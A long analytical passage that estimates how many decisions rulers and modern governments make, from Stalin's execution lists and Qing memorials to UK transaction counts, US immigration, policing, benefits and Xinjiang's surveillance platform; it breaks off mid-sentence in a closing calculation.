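In 1937 and 1938 the secret police sent Stalin lists of people they proposed to have shot or imprisoned. These people's lives and freedom depended on lists that he had hardly any basis for judging. Memorial, a Russian society that documented Soviet repression, published the lists with the presidential archive in 2002. The 383 lists date from February 1937 to September 1938 and contain about 44,500 names. Stalin's signature or comments appear on 357 of them. Other Soviet leaders also signed, Vyacheslav Molotov most often.

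The lists Stalin signed contain an average of about 77 names a day over the whole period, but they arrived in batches, so the rate on the days he signed was much higher. They grouped people by region and proposed punishment, and most gave only a name for each person. A military court then passed the sentence, usually after a hearing of a few minutes. The lists came without case files. If files had been included, Stalin would have needed about 445,000 minutes to spend ten minutes on each, roughly two and a half times the 180,000 minutes one person could spend on review in a year.

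These approvals were nominal as reviews of individual cases. Stalin knew very little about most of the cases, though he sometimes crossed out a name or changed a punishment, especially when he knew the person. But he had a great deal of control over the policy, and the lists existed because he wanted large numbers of people killed.

### Evidence that someone read the papers

A ruler's handwritten comments are stronger evidence that he reviewed a document. The best large collection comes from the Qing dynasty's Yongzheng emperor, who ruled China from 1722 to 1735. Trusted officials sent him confidential reports called palace memorials, and he wrote his answers on them in red ink. He also made the officials return the annotated papers, which is why so many survive. The First Historical Archives in Beijing published about 35,000 of the Chinese-language memorials, or seven to eight for each day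 of his reign of almost thirteen years.

Yongzheng himself gave higher numbers. In the edict that opens a printed selection of his replies, he wrote that twenty or thirty memorials sometimes arrived from the provinces in a day, and at most fifty or sixty. He claimed to have read and answered all of them himself, without help. The claim is boastful but not absurd, since fifty a day would have left him twelve minutes for each in a ten-hour day. Many of the surviving replies are only a few words long, such as a note that he had read the report, while others are long, angry or affectionate.

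The average from the archive and the emperor's claim measure different things. The archive has lost some papers, and the total of 35,000 leaves out memorials in Manchu, so the true average was higher than eight. The total also leaves out the routine memorials that went through the ordinary offices. A short note in red ink proves that the emperor saw a paper, but not that he weighed the grounds for it. Roughly ten to sixty papers a day is probably the highest rate at which there is good evidence of one ruler personally reading and answering papers for years, far below the 207 that reached Hongwu.

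A real check of serious cases can be much slower, as it was for Abraham Lincoln in 1862. After the war between the United States and the Dakota in Minnesota that year, a military commission condemned 303 Dakota men to death, some after trials lasting minutes. Lincoln had to approve the executions and asked for the full records. He told the Senate that December that he had ordered a careful examination of the trials. He first looked for men proved guilty of rape, found only two, and then separated those who had taken part in massacres from those who had fought in battles. He approved 39 executions, and one man received a reprieve before the rest were hanged.

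This took about three weeks, or 14 cases a day, and two lawyers went through the transcripts for him. Deciding all 303 afresh at two hours each would have cost him 606 hours, or 61 ten-hour days, in the middle of the Civil War. What he personally reviewed was mainly the test for choosing between cases, and the lawyers' results. Even so, the check reversed 87% of the death sentences. (Whether the remaining trials deserved his confidence is another question, since he was relying on the commission's own records of them.)

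### Busy days and interested witnesses

| Person in charge | Source | Unit and total | Period | Daily rate | What the figure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Emperor of Qin | Sima Qian | Documents, one *shi* | A day's quota | About 30 kg | Reading, as critics described it |
| Prefect Subatianus Aquila | P.Yale I 61 | 1,804 petitions | About 2.5 days | About 720 | Receipt |
| Hongwu | Ming Veritable Records | 1,660 memorials; 3,391 matters | 8 days, 1384 | 207; 424 | Receipt |
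| Philip II | Parker | Over 1,250 petitions | March 1571 | 40 | Receipt |
| Philip II | Parker | About 16,000 petitions | August 1583 to December 1584 | 31 | Receipt |
| Yongzheng | First Historical Archives | About 35,000 palace memorials | 1722–1735 | 7 to 8 | Receipt, with written replies on many |
| Yongzheng | His own edict | Palace memorials | Busy days | 20 to 60 | Review, by his own account |
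| Palmerston | Correspondence over the quarrel | About 28,000 despatches | 1848 | 77 | Receipt and sending by his office |
| Lincoln | Message to the Senate | 303 death sentences | About 3 weeks, 1862 | 14 | Review, mostly by two lawyers |
| Stalin | Memorial | About 44,500 names on 383 lists | February 1937 to September 1938 | 77 | Approval, usually by signature |

The rates fall as the periods get longer. The two highest counts of papers cover a few days each, and somebody recorded them because they were remarkable. A supervising secretary who wanted to impress the emperor with the burden of business would probably have chosen a busy week. Philip's rate in one heavy month was about 30% above his average over seventeen months, which gives a rough idea of the effect. The gap is wider for Yongzheng. By his own account, his busiest days brought six or eight times the average calculated from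 the surviving archive, though lost papers account for an unknown part of the difference.

Philip's ratio would reduce Hongwu's 207 memorials a day to about 160, and Yongzheng's would reduce them to around 30. Neither ratio really applies to another court, but they show why it would be unsound to multiply Zhang's eight days into a yearly total of 75,000 memorials when nobody has shown that the rest of the year was like those eight days.

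Several of these figures come from people who had a motive to exaggerate. The two men who left Qin wanted to show that the emperor clung to power, and a large volume of documents supported their case. Yongzheng wanted his officials to know that he read everything. Palmerston's defenders needed the Foreign Office to sound overwhelmed. Critics and admirers may both overstate a ruler's workload, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than usual. The most trustworthy figures come from clerks or historians who counted items one at a time, as with the Yale papyrus and Parker's petitions, but these mostly measure how many documents were received.

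The rates are also hard to compare because they count different units. Hongwu's 207 memorials are a closer equivalent to Philip's 40 petitions than his 424 matters are. A name on one of Stalin's lists took a few seconds to read and decided whether a person lived. A despatch to Palmerston might run to twenty pages and require no decision. The highest rate in the table therefore means little as a human record, partly because shorter documents produce higher rates.

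### When the papers outran the ruler

The simplest way for a ruler to read more was to work longer, and the First Emperor's quota, if it existed, required him to do so. Working longer adds a few hours of reading at most, and a ruler does that extra reading when tired.

Most rulers had other people read their papers first. Philip relied on his secretary Mateo Vázquez to sort and summarise them, and in the 1580s a small committee that met in the evenings took over much of the sorting. Yongzheng, though he boasted of working alone, gave urgent military business to a few trusted men, whose group grew into the Grand Council, the main advisory body of later Qing emperors. Lincoln also had his two lawyers read first, but he gave them a definite test to apply.

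In Ptolemaic and Roman Egypt, a petitioner who hoped the king or the prefect would hear the case received a line directing a local official to deal with it. The line might carry some weight with that official, but it usually left him to establish the facts. For land patents, Congress delegated even the signature, letting a secretary sign for the president. Stalin's police reduced each person's case to a name, which saved him time but left him nothing to check.

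Queen Victoria could not reduce the number of despatches and did not want to read them all, so she relied on a threat. Her memorandum of 1850 warned that she would regard further failures as a breach of faith that could justify dismissing the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston. In December 1851, Palmerston expressed approval of Louis-Napoleon's coup in Paris without consulting her or the cabinet, and the prime minister, Lord John Russell, dismissed him. This one discovery was enough to remove him, but only after several years of complaints and with the prime minister's support.

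Hongwu's arrangements lasted the least well. About two months after Zhang's report, he ordered the Ministry of Justice and the Censorate, the agency that investigated officials, to discuss in detail every case involving a heavy sentence. A separate court was then to review the cases and send him recommendations. The entry does not connect this order with the eight days, but the order meant that such cases reached him with a proposed answer. Under later emperors, the grand secretaries did this for government business in general, screening documents from all the agencies and drafting replies for the emperor to approve. According to Samurai Archives, Hongwu's successors were less active in processing memorials, and serious bottlenecks developed. In July 1384, two months before the count, Hongwu had forbidden the palace eunuchs to concern themselves with government. By the late Ming, according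 to Samurai Archives, the eunuchs and the grand secretaries had gained considerable power over policy and administration, under a succession of emperors who took little interest in governing.

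## Estimating a whole government's yearly total

Modern agencies record far more of their dealings with the public than Hongwu's clerks did, but each does so in its own way, and hardly any government publishes a total for the whole state. An outsider can build a total from the bottom up, by adding counts of particular kinds of decision such as permits and fines, or from the top down, by listing everything a government does for the public, assigning a yearly volume to each item, and removing the items that involve no decision. Straub and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute, used the top-down method for the UK's central government in 2024.

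### From a list of services to a total

The estimate started from a list of services that civil servants working on digital services maintained among themselves, because the government had no official public list. It included 377 active services, such as getting a passport or claiming a benefit, run by 57 organisations.

They then looked for the number of transactions each service handled in a year. The government published these numbers until 2017 on a website called the Performance Platform. The researchers matched services by name to the platform, then to older figures from its staff, and finally searched the web. They found figures for only 118 services. Many of the others were too new, because the government had created them for the Covid pandemic or for Britain's departure from the EU.

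For the remaining 259, they estimated the volume from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page. They measured how well their model fitted with a statistic called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average).

The model scored 0.81, a good fit, on a scale where 1 means getting every known volume exactly right and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. But services without records tend to be newer than those with them, so the model may be less accurate for them. It could also go out of date if people start asking a chatbot about a benefit instead of opening the web page.

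Finally, they went through all 377 services and picked out 201 that require an official decision. In symbols, the method amounts to

V = n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + n₃₇₇q₃₇₇,

where n is a service's yearly transactions and q is the average number of decisions that each transaction produces. Setting every q to 1 gives a count of transactions, about 965 million a year. Setting q to 0 for everything outside the 201 services leaves about 143 million, or 15%.

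In practice, q is rarely 0 or 1. The family claiming help with rent might make three transactions and get four matters settled, so its q would be 4 ÷ 3. If the office had also asked them for more payslips five times, q would have been 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. The 143 million could therefore be too high or too low as a count of matters, even for the services it covers.

More than 600 million of the 965 million transactions come from one service, which lets anyone check whether a vehicle is taxed. Straub and colleagues attribute this volume partly to cameras that read number plates and partly to insurers, who have to check often. These checks don't decide anything about anyone. Dividing a ruler's reviewing time by 965 million instead of 143 million would make the share of decisions he could review look almost seven times smaller than it is.

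The 377 services vary widely in size. Including the vehicle checks, the mean is about 2.6 million transactions a year, but the median is about 44,000. An older count in the Government Digital Service's *Transactions explorer* was similarly skewed, with 44 services handling over 88% of all transactions. Anyone repeating the estimate should therefore spend most of their time on the counts for the largest services.

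Straub and colleagues point out that errors in the model hardly affect the total of 965 million, because recorded figures supply 866 million of it and the model only 99 million. But such errors may matter for the 143 million. Without the vehicle checks, the model supplies at least 27% of what remains. It would supply 69% of the 143 million in the extreme case where all 99 million belong to services that involve decisions.

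They also note that their total is close to the 1.03 billion that the Performance Platform showed in 2017. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most of their recorded volumes came from the platform or its staff. The platform's total also included passengers arriving at the border, whom the study left out.

### What the British total leaves out

The study counts transactions that start something new. It includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but nothing officials do about the almost 1.4 million existing claims. Similarly, a staff member replying to a reader under the Government Digital Service's *Latest data on government transactions* (2013) said that the service's State Pension figure, about 570,000 a year, covered only new claims. Many of the decisions people care about most, such as stopping a payment or demanding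 money back, come after the first claim.

The list may also be incomplete. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) counts around 780 central government services, about twice as many, although it defines them differently. If 400 missing services were each of median size, they would add fewer than 18 million transactions, but one or two very large services could add far more. Some of the 176 services outside the 201 may also involve decisions, because the researchers couldn't classify all of them, either for lack of information or because only account holders had access.

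The largest omissions are local councils, the health service and the police. Straub and colleagues say they are confident that a full count of transactions would be "in the tens of billions at least". This is a judgment rather than a measurement, based on the almost one billion transactions they counted.

There are some grounds for doubting a total of 10 billion a year. Sargeant (2012), announcing the first official list in *Data Driven Delivery*, put central and local government together at 1.5 billion transactions a year. According to the 2025 review, 1.3 million people deal with the health service each day, which adds about 475 million a year at one transaction each. The two figures add up to about 2 billion. Reaching 10 billion would require counting much smaller units, such as every blood test and every search of a police database.

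The total could also reach 10 billion if it included queries that one computer sends to another. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) alone would then supply almost half. According to DVLA (2025), in the year to March 2025 the agency handled nearly 5 billion digital interactions and 99.4 million customer transactions, issued 12.5 million driving licences, and made just over 832,000 decisions about whether somebody was medically fit to drive. Its work that year comes to 832,000 items if we count medical decisions, and about 6,000 times as many if we count digital interactions. An earlier DVLA report shows that its automated enquiries grew from 1.5 billion to 4.4 billion in the three years to 2023–24, but the agency surely did not make three times as many decisions.

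### A Swedish count of decisions

Sweden provides a rare count of decisions rather than transactions. Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, surveyed government agencies about their automated decisions. The 13 that answered had made 148 million decisions about private individuals and firms in 2019. That is about 14 for each of Sweden's 10.3 million inhabitants, compared with about two per inhabitant for the 143 million in the British study.

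At the Swedish rate, the UK's central government would make about 960 million decisions a year, compared with the 143 million based on the British study. (Most of the 965 million transactions are vehicle checks, so the similar figure is a coincidence.) Some of the difference is probably real. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) examined parental benefit, learner's permits and the yearly taxation of individuals. A Swedish taxpayer gets a tax decision every year, while most British employees pay tax through their employer and never file a return. But much of the difference must come from decisions the British study leaves out, especially those on existing claims. The 143 million is therefore best treated as a low estimate, and a figure approaching a billion is plausible.

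### The 84% estimate

People often quote another result from Straub and colleagues, that highly automatable services handle 84% of the 143 million transactions. They read each service's web page, worked out which tasks officials would have to perform, and labelled each task routine or non-routine using a scheme from labour economics. They counted a service as highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. Saving one minute on each transaction in these services would free about 2 million working hours a year, the equivalent of 1,200 full-time jobs.

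The 84% is not a success rate, because no machine attempted any of these tasks. The researchers worked mostly without the officials who run the services, and they assumed that every task takes equally long. A service with nine filing tasks and one hard judgement would score 90% even if the judgement took up most of the day. They also did not measure how much of the work was already automated. In Sweden, computers made 121 million of the 148 million decisions in 2019 (82%) without human involvement, and Riksrevisionen found that none of these automated decisions used AI. A high share of routine work may therefore reflect what ordinary software can do more than what AI can do.

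The 2024 estimate is also dated, because it treats non-routine tasks as hard to automate, and language models can now do many of them, such as summarising a file or drafting a reasoned letter. The researchers expected this and separately examined 20 services with relatively few routine tasks, rating the potential for generative AI as medium in 14 and high in one. The tools the government has built since are more modest. The OECD describes tools that convert old planning documents into map data, analyse replies to public consultations and search parliamentary debates. All three help officials, but none decides a case. If the study were repeated now, the 84% would probably rise, but it still wouldn't measure how many decisions the government lets machines make.

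### Newer British figures

The 2025 review reports that 2.7 million people complete a transaction with central government every day. According to a footnote, this is the old Performance Platform's yearly total of 1.03 billion converted to a daily figure, so it isn't a newer count. Dividing that total by 365 gives 2.8 million, not 2.7 million. The platform also counted transactions, not people, so someone who renewed a passport and taxed a car on the same day would count twice.

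Other recent figures count users. The review gives just over 3 million accounts in October 2024 on GOV.UK One Login, a single account for government services. By January 2026 over 13 million people had used it, according to the Government Digital Service's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026). The number of decisions may not have changed, since most of these people were probably just signing in a new way. A better total may eventually come from the yearly performance data that departments were to start sharing with each other in August 2026, under a plan in the Government Digital Service's *Measuring how digital services perform*.

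Canada already has an official inventory of services across the whole government, which its Treasury Board publishes on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The board calls a service high-volume if it handles 45,000 or more transactions a year across all channels, according to Global Government Forum's *Only 55% of high-volume Canadian government services meet standards, official figures reveal*. About half of the services in the British study would fall below that threshold.

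### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, and its interior ministry regularly announces how much people use Absher, the platform on which they renew identity cards, residence permits and passports and obtain exit and re-entry visas. Absher recorded 240,268,250 transactions in the first half of 2026, according to Ajel News' *Absher platform records over 240 million digital transactions in H1 2026* (2026). Of these, 174,906,632, or 73%, were not decisions but views of a document in the app's digital wallet, such as an identity card.

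That leaves 65 million, or about 131 million a year if the second half is similar. Three bodies that probably make real decisions handle public security (mostly traffic), passports and civil registration. Together they account for 36.5 million, or 15% of the announced total, and even this may include enquiries and payments. A king who took the announced total as the number of decisions made in his name would overestimate that number by a factor of at least 3.7, and perhaps more than six.

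The announced totals also depend on what the ministry includes. Alriyadh Daily's *Over 8.5 Million Electronic Transactions Processed on Absher Platform* gives about 8.5 million for December 2024, and the same paper's *Over 42 Million E-transactions Conducted via Absher Platform in May 2025* gives 42.6 million five months later. Of the May transactions, 31.7 million were document views. Without them the total is 10.9 million, 28% more than in December. Scene Now Saudi's *Official Absher Platform Processes 16.5 Million Transactions in April* (2026) gives 16.5 million for April 2026, although the average for that half-year was 40 million a month. The ministry probably left out document views again, but 16.5 million would be unusually high even for a count that excludes them.

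The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Its federal bodies processed 173.7 million digital transactions in 2024, according to Fast Company Middle East, which counts 131.5 million website visits separately, so the transactions are not just visits. SAMENA Trends (2025) lists some of the digital activity behind such figures, including 115,600 enquiries, 243,800 payments of alms and donations, and 125,700 religious rulings given online. A donation is not a government decision, and a religious ruling is usually advice. These counts are tiny compared with 173.7 million, but without a full breakdown the total is only a rough ceiling on the decisions that federal bodies made online.

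Larger numbers from the UAE are even less useful. *Digital ID adoption surges* (Rasheed) reports that UAE Pass, the national digital identity, had enabled over 2.6 billion transactions and 600 million log-ins. These seem to be running totals, and more than 140 of the organisations that use the system are private. *Dubai RTA revenue posts annual climb of 20.6%* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Dubai's transport authority alone recorded over 628 million digital transactions in 2025, more than three times the federal total for 2024. Gulf News reports 11 million transactions on the authority's website and 48 million enquiries and requests to plan a journey, which together would account for less than a tenth of the 628 million. Dubai has about 4 million residents, so the rest can hardly be permits and are more likely to be small payments for fares and parking.

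### A checklist for building a total

- Choose one unit and one year. The British 965 million mixes volumes from several years, so it doesn't describe any particular one.
- Remove log-ins, document views, status checks and queries between computers. If an agency publishes only a combined figure, call it a ceiling.
- Count a payment together with the decision that caused it. The Government Digital Service's *Annual volume of transactions by service* lists 179 million payments made by the tax authority and 60 million received, alongside 99 million transactions for the payroll tax system. Adding all three could count the same tax bill twice.
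- Check whether a platform's total already includes the totals of the agencies that use it.
- List separately anything a fixed rule settles. The largest entry in the same British list is a tax on share purchases, with 391 million transactions, and the tax office exercises no judgement over an ordinary purchase.
- Add telephone, paper and face-to-face cases. Almost half of the UK's central government services still had no digital route in 2025, and the DVLA was processing about 45,000 letters a day.
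- Add decisions on existing cases, such as reassessments, suspensions and demands for repayment.
- Add decisions that nobody applied for. A list of services will miss a fine, an arrest or a tax investigation, because the state starts those itself.
- Add regional and local government, health and policing, or state clearly that the total excludes them.
- Look up the largest services one by one and use a model only for the small ones. Then report how much of the final number, and not just of the total before filtering, comes from records, from the model and from guesswork.

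## Counting permits, benefits, policing and procurement decisions

A total built from the bottom up starts with single fields, and for many of them agencies publish figures that are only months old. Converting each figure into decisions and dividing it by the population gives a rate that can serve for another country:

decisions per 1,000 residents = 1,000 × decisions in a year ÷ residents.

A state of 50 million people has 50,000 groups of 1,000, so multiplying the rate by 50,000 gives its yearly number.

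### Immigration cases and visas

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for green cards, citizenship, work permits and similar benefits. It releases its figures by quarter. Esterline (2026), in *Legal Immigration in Numbers*, a series of updates from the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, reports 2.5 million completed cases for July to September 2025. For the quarter before, Esterline gives 2.7 million and describes January to March as similar. The agency then completed 1.8 million in the last three months of 2025, which Esterline puts at 41% below a year earlier, so the figure for the end of 2024 must have been about 3.05 million. The four quarters of fiscal year 2025 come to

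3.05 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 2.5 ≈ 11 million cases.

*U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services*, an undated page on the US government's performance website, gives a figure of more than 32,500 requests a day. That makes 11.9 million a year over 365 days or 8.1 million over 250 working days, so 11 million is at least plausible.

The agency counts by form, and it has more than 190 types of form. Somebody applying for a green card may also file one form for a work permit and another for permission to travel while waiting. These are three separate matters, so it is reasonable to count three. Counting repeat filings separately is harder to justify. Aho (2026) notes in *New Dashboard Reveals Insights Into USCIS Backlogs and Processing Trends* that long delays cause more repeat filings, so a slow agency can end up with more decisions to make about the same people.

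Three other parts of the US government decide immigration cases. A letter from the Office of Rep. Roy, a Texas congressman who wants less immigration, puts the number of temporary visas issued at over 10 million a year, excluding refusals. EOIR, the agency that runs the immigration courts, reported more than 722,000 completed cases in the first 11 months of fiscal 2025. The Department of Labor's *Permanent Employment Program* (2025) lists 148,227 applications as processed, but employers withdrew 6,730, which leaves 141,497 decisions. Adding all three to the USCIS cases gives about 22 million, twice the USCIS figure alone.

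USCIS also answers queries from other public bodies. NTD's *USCIS Issued 196,000 Alien Removal Notices in 2025* (2025) reports more than 206 million eligibility checks and 48 million voter verifications, together 23 times the number of completed cases. Like the British vehicle checks, these checks aren't decisions, and any refusal that follows is counted under the office that makes it. The total does include the 196,000 removal notices, although nobody applied for them.

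The 11 million figure may already be out of date. Esterline reports fewer than 1.6 million completed cases for April to June 2026, a pace of under 6.4 million a year, with a record 12.8 million pending. Some groups had almost stopped getting decisions. In January 2026 the agency completed 56 green card applications for refugees, down from an earlier average of 2,878 a month. A ruler who reviewed all 56 would learn nothing about the thousands of people still waiting, because the agency had not yet made decisions about them.

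European consulates handle a similar volume of visas. According to Business Today's *Schengen visa data 2025* (2026), they received nearly 12 million applications in 2025 for short stays in the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them, and issued over 10 million visas. Applications vary with events such as the pandemic. The European Commission's *Visa applications reach 11.7 million in EU and Schengen associated countries* (2025) gives 17 million for 2019, before the pandemic, and 7.5 million for 2022.

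These are applications received, so they include a few that people withdrew and some that consulates decided the following year. Each traveller, even a small child, applies separately, so one application is close to one matter. The count excludes long-stay visas, residence permits and Ireland, which runs its own visa policy. The European Commission's *Short-stay visas issued by Schengen countries* (2024) lists Croatia, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania on a separate sheet.

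### Planning permission in England

English councils decided 298,100 planning applications in the year to March 2026 and granted 259,600 (87%), according to *Planning applications in England* (2026). With about 58.6 million residents, England had 5.1 decisions per 1,000 people. Northern Ireland, which has its own planning system, had a similar rate. The Department for Infrastructure's *Northern Ireland Planning Statistics* (2026) gives 8,774 decisions for 2025/26, or about 4.5 per 1,000 people. Neighbouring systems with similar rules should have similar rates, so this match suggests that neither count leaves out a large share of decisions. It doesn't prove that the rate would fit a very different country.

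The English figure covers full and outline permission, the approval of details left open by an outline permission, and changes to the conditions attached to a permission. It excludes appeals, which the Planning Inspectorate hears. *The planning marathon* (Warth, 2026) reports that the Inspectorate made 19,190 decisions in the twelve months to June 2026. Most of these concern cases that a council has already decided or has failed to decide in time. An appeal should count as a second decision because the inspector may reach a different result, but it doesn't add a building project.

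Nearly half of the decisions in early 2026 were about alterations to people's own homes. Outline applications for housing estates are much larger. Developers made 3,110 of these in 2025, 3% fewer than in 2024, but the number of homes in them rose by 54%, from 134,000 to 206,000. The average application grew from 42 homes to 66, so the number of applications alone does not show how much was at stake.

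### Disability, welfare and medical claims

In the United States, a person who applies to the Social Security Administration for disability benefits can get several decisions on the same claim. A state agency first decides whether the person is medically disabled. If refused, the claimant can request a reconsideration, and then a hearing before a judge employed by the administration. The administration's workload figures for fiscal 2023 show about 2 million initial determinations, roughly half a million reconsiderations and almost 400,000 hearings, for a total of about 2.9 million decisions.

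Counting claimants instead would give about 2 million. The larger figure, 2.9 million, is better for counting decisions because each official looks at the evidence again and can reach a different answer. It excludes refusals that local offices make before anyone considers a claimant's health, for instance because the person earns too much. It also excludes reviews of current recipients, who can lose the benefit as a result.

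Britain's main working-age benefit is Universal Credit, which tops up low incomes. People make new claims at a rate of roughly 50,000 a week, going by the statistics of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), or about 2.5 million a year. But the department works out the amount again every month from the claimant's latest wages. About 6.5 million households were receiving the benefit in 2025, so it made about

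6.5 million × 12 = 78 million

monthly calculations, some thirty times the number of new claims.

It isn't obvious whether these calculations count as decisions. A computer does nearly all of them by formula, so the choice lies in the rule. Yet each one determines how much a family has to live on that month, and it can be wrong in ways the rule's writers didn't foresee. Four working mothers took the department to court over one such fault. When payday fell on a weekend, their employers sometimes paid them a few days early, so two pay packets landed in one monthly period and none in the next. Their benefit swung up and down as if their wages had doubled and then vanished. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the department had acted irrationally in not fixing this. A ruler could have found the fault by reading one affected family's file, if somebody had picked it for him. It makes sense to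 list the 78 million calculations on a separate line, so that readers can include or exclude them.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. CMS says its contractors process about 1.1 billion claims a year from doctors, hospitals and other providers. The contractors almost always use software to decide whether to pay a claim. One claim can list several treatments, and the contractor can pay for some and reject others, so there are more decisions than claims.

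The 1.1 billion covers only the part of Medicare in which the government pays providers directly. More than half of those eligible now belong to private plans that Medicare funds. According to KFF, a health research organisation, these plans received nearly 50 million requests for approval before treatment in 2023 and fully or partly refused 3.2 million of them. Private insurers make these decisions under a public programme with public money, so it is debatable whether they count as decisions of the state.

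Most English patients never generate a claim, because the health service generally employs the staff who treat them or pays practices by number of patients. How a country pays its doctors can therefore change its total by hundreds of millions of decisions, but this has no obvious connection with how much power its officials have.

### Police stops and camera fines

Police in England and Wales carried out about 535,000 stop and searches in the year to March 2024, according to the Home Office, or about 9 per 1,000 residents. In the United States, the Stanford Open Policing Project, which collects records from state and city police forces, estimated more than 20 million traffic stops a year in the 2010s, or about 60 per 1,000. American police may well stop people more often, but these figures aren't enough to tell, because the British one omits drivers whom police stop but don't search, and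 the American one omits pedestrians.

A traffic stop also involves more than one decision. The officer decides whether to stop the car, sometimes whether to search it, and then whether to give a warning, a ticket or nothing. Counting one decision per stop therefore gives a minimum. The decision to stop is usually the most poorly recorded, because officers record the drivers they stop but not the hundreds they let pass.

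Cameras leave a more complete record. According to the Home Office, police in England and Wales deal with about 2.5 million speeding offences a year, nearly all caught on camera. That is 40 per 1,000 residents. The Dutch fine collection agency, the CJIB, handles about 8 million traffic fines a year in a country of 18 million people, or about 440 per 1,000. Most of those also come from cameras.

The Dutch count includes some offences other than speeding, such as using a phone at the wheel, but these explain only a small part of the elevenfold difference. The threshold for issuing a fine probably matters more. On most Dutch roads a driver can be fined for going 4 km/h too fast, after a small correction for measurement error. English forces commonly wait until a driver exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 mph. An official who changes the threshold can add or remove millions of decisions even if drivers'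 speeds stay the same.

In counting decisions from camera records, it is safer to count offences that ended in some outcome than to count letters, because one offence can produce three letters. In England the first letter asks the car's owner who was driving. The police then offer that driver a training course or a fine, or send the case to court.

### One week in southern Xinjiang

In June 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, a region in northwest China with a large Muslim population, were using software to select people for investigation. The software, called the Integrated Joint Operation Platform (IJOP), gathered data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and other sources, and listed people it classed as suspicious. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published several leaked documents about it in 2019.

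One of them is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). It confirms the figure that people usually quote. From 19 to 25 June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people, in four southern prefectures and not in the whole region. Officials reported these outcomes:

- 15,683 people sent to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps
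- 706 criminally detained
- 2,096 placed under preventive surveillance
- 5,508 whom the police could not detain for the time being

These add up to 23,993, which leaves 419 people unaccounted for. The figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, which is 200 too many. The errors could be from the original or from the English translation, which also names one prefecture twice in the same list. They are too small to change the overall result.

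The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched the official templates completely. Sums that don't quite add up are also to be expected in real paperwork that local offices compiled in a hurry, though a careful forger could have included them on purpose.

Whether a flag was a decision depends on how often the police acted on it. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that the authorities thought almost everyone the system flagged deserved detention or internment. They locked up 16,389 of the 24,412 people flagged, or 67%. Leaving out those they could not detain and the 419 with no recorded outcome, they locked up 89% and put the rest under surveillance. The bulletin has no category for people the police checked and cleared. By the test that the EU's Court of Justice applied to credit scores,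 the platform was very probably making the decision in most cases. But the officials who chose the criteria wanted mass internment, so the software may only have supplied names for a decision they had already made.

About 10 million people lived in the four prefectures, which makes 2.4 flags per 1,000 residents in one week. The week came in the middle of a campaign, so multiplying by 52 to get an annual figure would be as unsound as multiplying Hongwu's eight days. Even so, at ten minutes each, that week's 24,412 files would have taken 244,120 minutes to review, more than the 180,000 that one person would have for review in a year.

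### Contracts

US federal agencies enter their contracts in the Federal Procurement Data System, which recorded roughly 6 million contract actions a year in the early 2020s, or 18 per 1,000 residents. The EU publishes around 250,000 contract award notices a year in Tenders Electronic Daily, or 0.6 per 1,000 residents. The American rate is about thirty times the European one, even though it covers only the federal government and the European figure includes regions and towns.

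The American unit, the action, is much smaller. It can be a new contract, an order under an existing one, or a change to either, including a change that involves no money. If an agency signs one contract for office supplies, places 200 orders under it and corrects the delivery address twice, it adds 203 actions. In Europe the same contract might produce one notice. European law requires notices only for contracts above certain values, which from 2026 start at €140,000 for supplies bought by central governments and €5.4 million for building works. Most public purchases are smaller and never appear in the notices.

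A count of decisions should include new contracts and orders but not corrections. For the European data, it should count each award within a notice separately, since one notice may divide a hospital's purchases among a dozen firms. Neither system records small purchases that officials make with a government payment card, or how someone decided what requirements to write. That decision may matter most, because an official who describes a machine that only one firm makes has in effect already chosen the winner.

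### Rates for a state of 50 million

The Migration Policy Institute's *Frequently Requested Statistics on Immigrants and Immigration in the United States* reports that 50.2 million immigrants make up 14.8% of US residents, which implies a population of about 339 million. The American rates in the table all use this population, even though the figures come from different years. This introduces an error of a few per cent at most, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

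| Field | Country | Year | Number | Unit | Source | Per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | United States | Fiscal 2025 | About 11 million | Completed cases | Esterline | 32 |
| Short-stay visas | Schengen area | 2025 | Nearly 12 million | Applications received | Business Today | 27 |
| Planning | England | Year to March 2026 | 298,100 | Applications decided | *Planning applications in England* | 5 |
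| Disability benefits | United States | Fiscal 2023 | About 2.9 million | Determinations and appeals | Social Security Administration | 9 |
| Universal Credit | Great Britain | Mid-2020s | About 2.5 million | New claims | DWP | 37 |
| Police searches | England and Wales | Year to March 2024 | About 535,000 | Stop and searches | Home Office | 9 |
| Traffic stops | United States | 2010s | Over 20 million | Stops | Stanford Open Policing Project | 60 |
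| Speeding | England and Wales | Early 2020s | About 2.5 million | Offences | Home Office | 40 |
| Traffic fines | Netherlands | Early 2020s | About 8 million | Fines | CJIB | 440 |
| Procurement | United States | Early 2020s | About 6 million | Federal contract actions | Federal Procurement Data System | 18 |
| Procurement | EU | Early 2020s | About 250,000 | Award notices | Tenders Electronic Daily | 0.6 |
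| Universal Credit | Great Britain | 2025 | About 78 million | Monthly calculations | DWP | 1,160 |
| Medicare | United States | Mid-2020s | About 1.1 billion | Claims processed | CMS | 3,200 |
| Policing platform | Four prefectures in Xinjiang | 19–25 June 2017 | 24,412 | People flagged | Autonomous Regional Party Committee | 2.4 in one week |

Suppose the imaginary state enforces speed limits as England does and records contracts as the EU does. Taking the fields in the order of the table, its rate is

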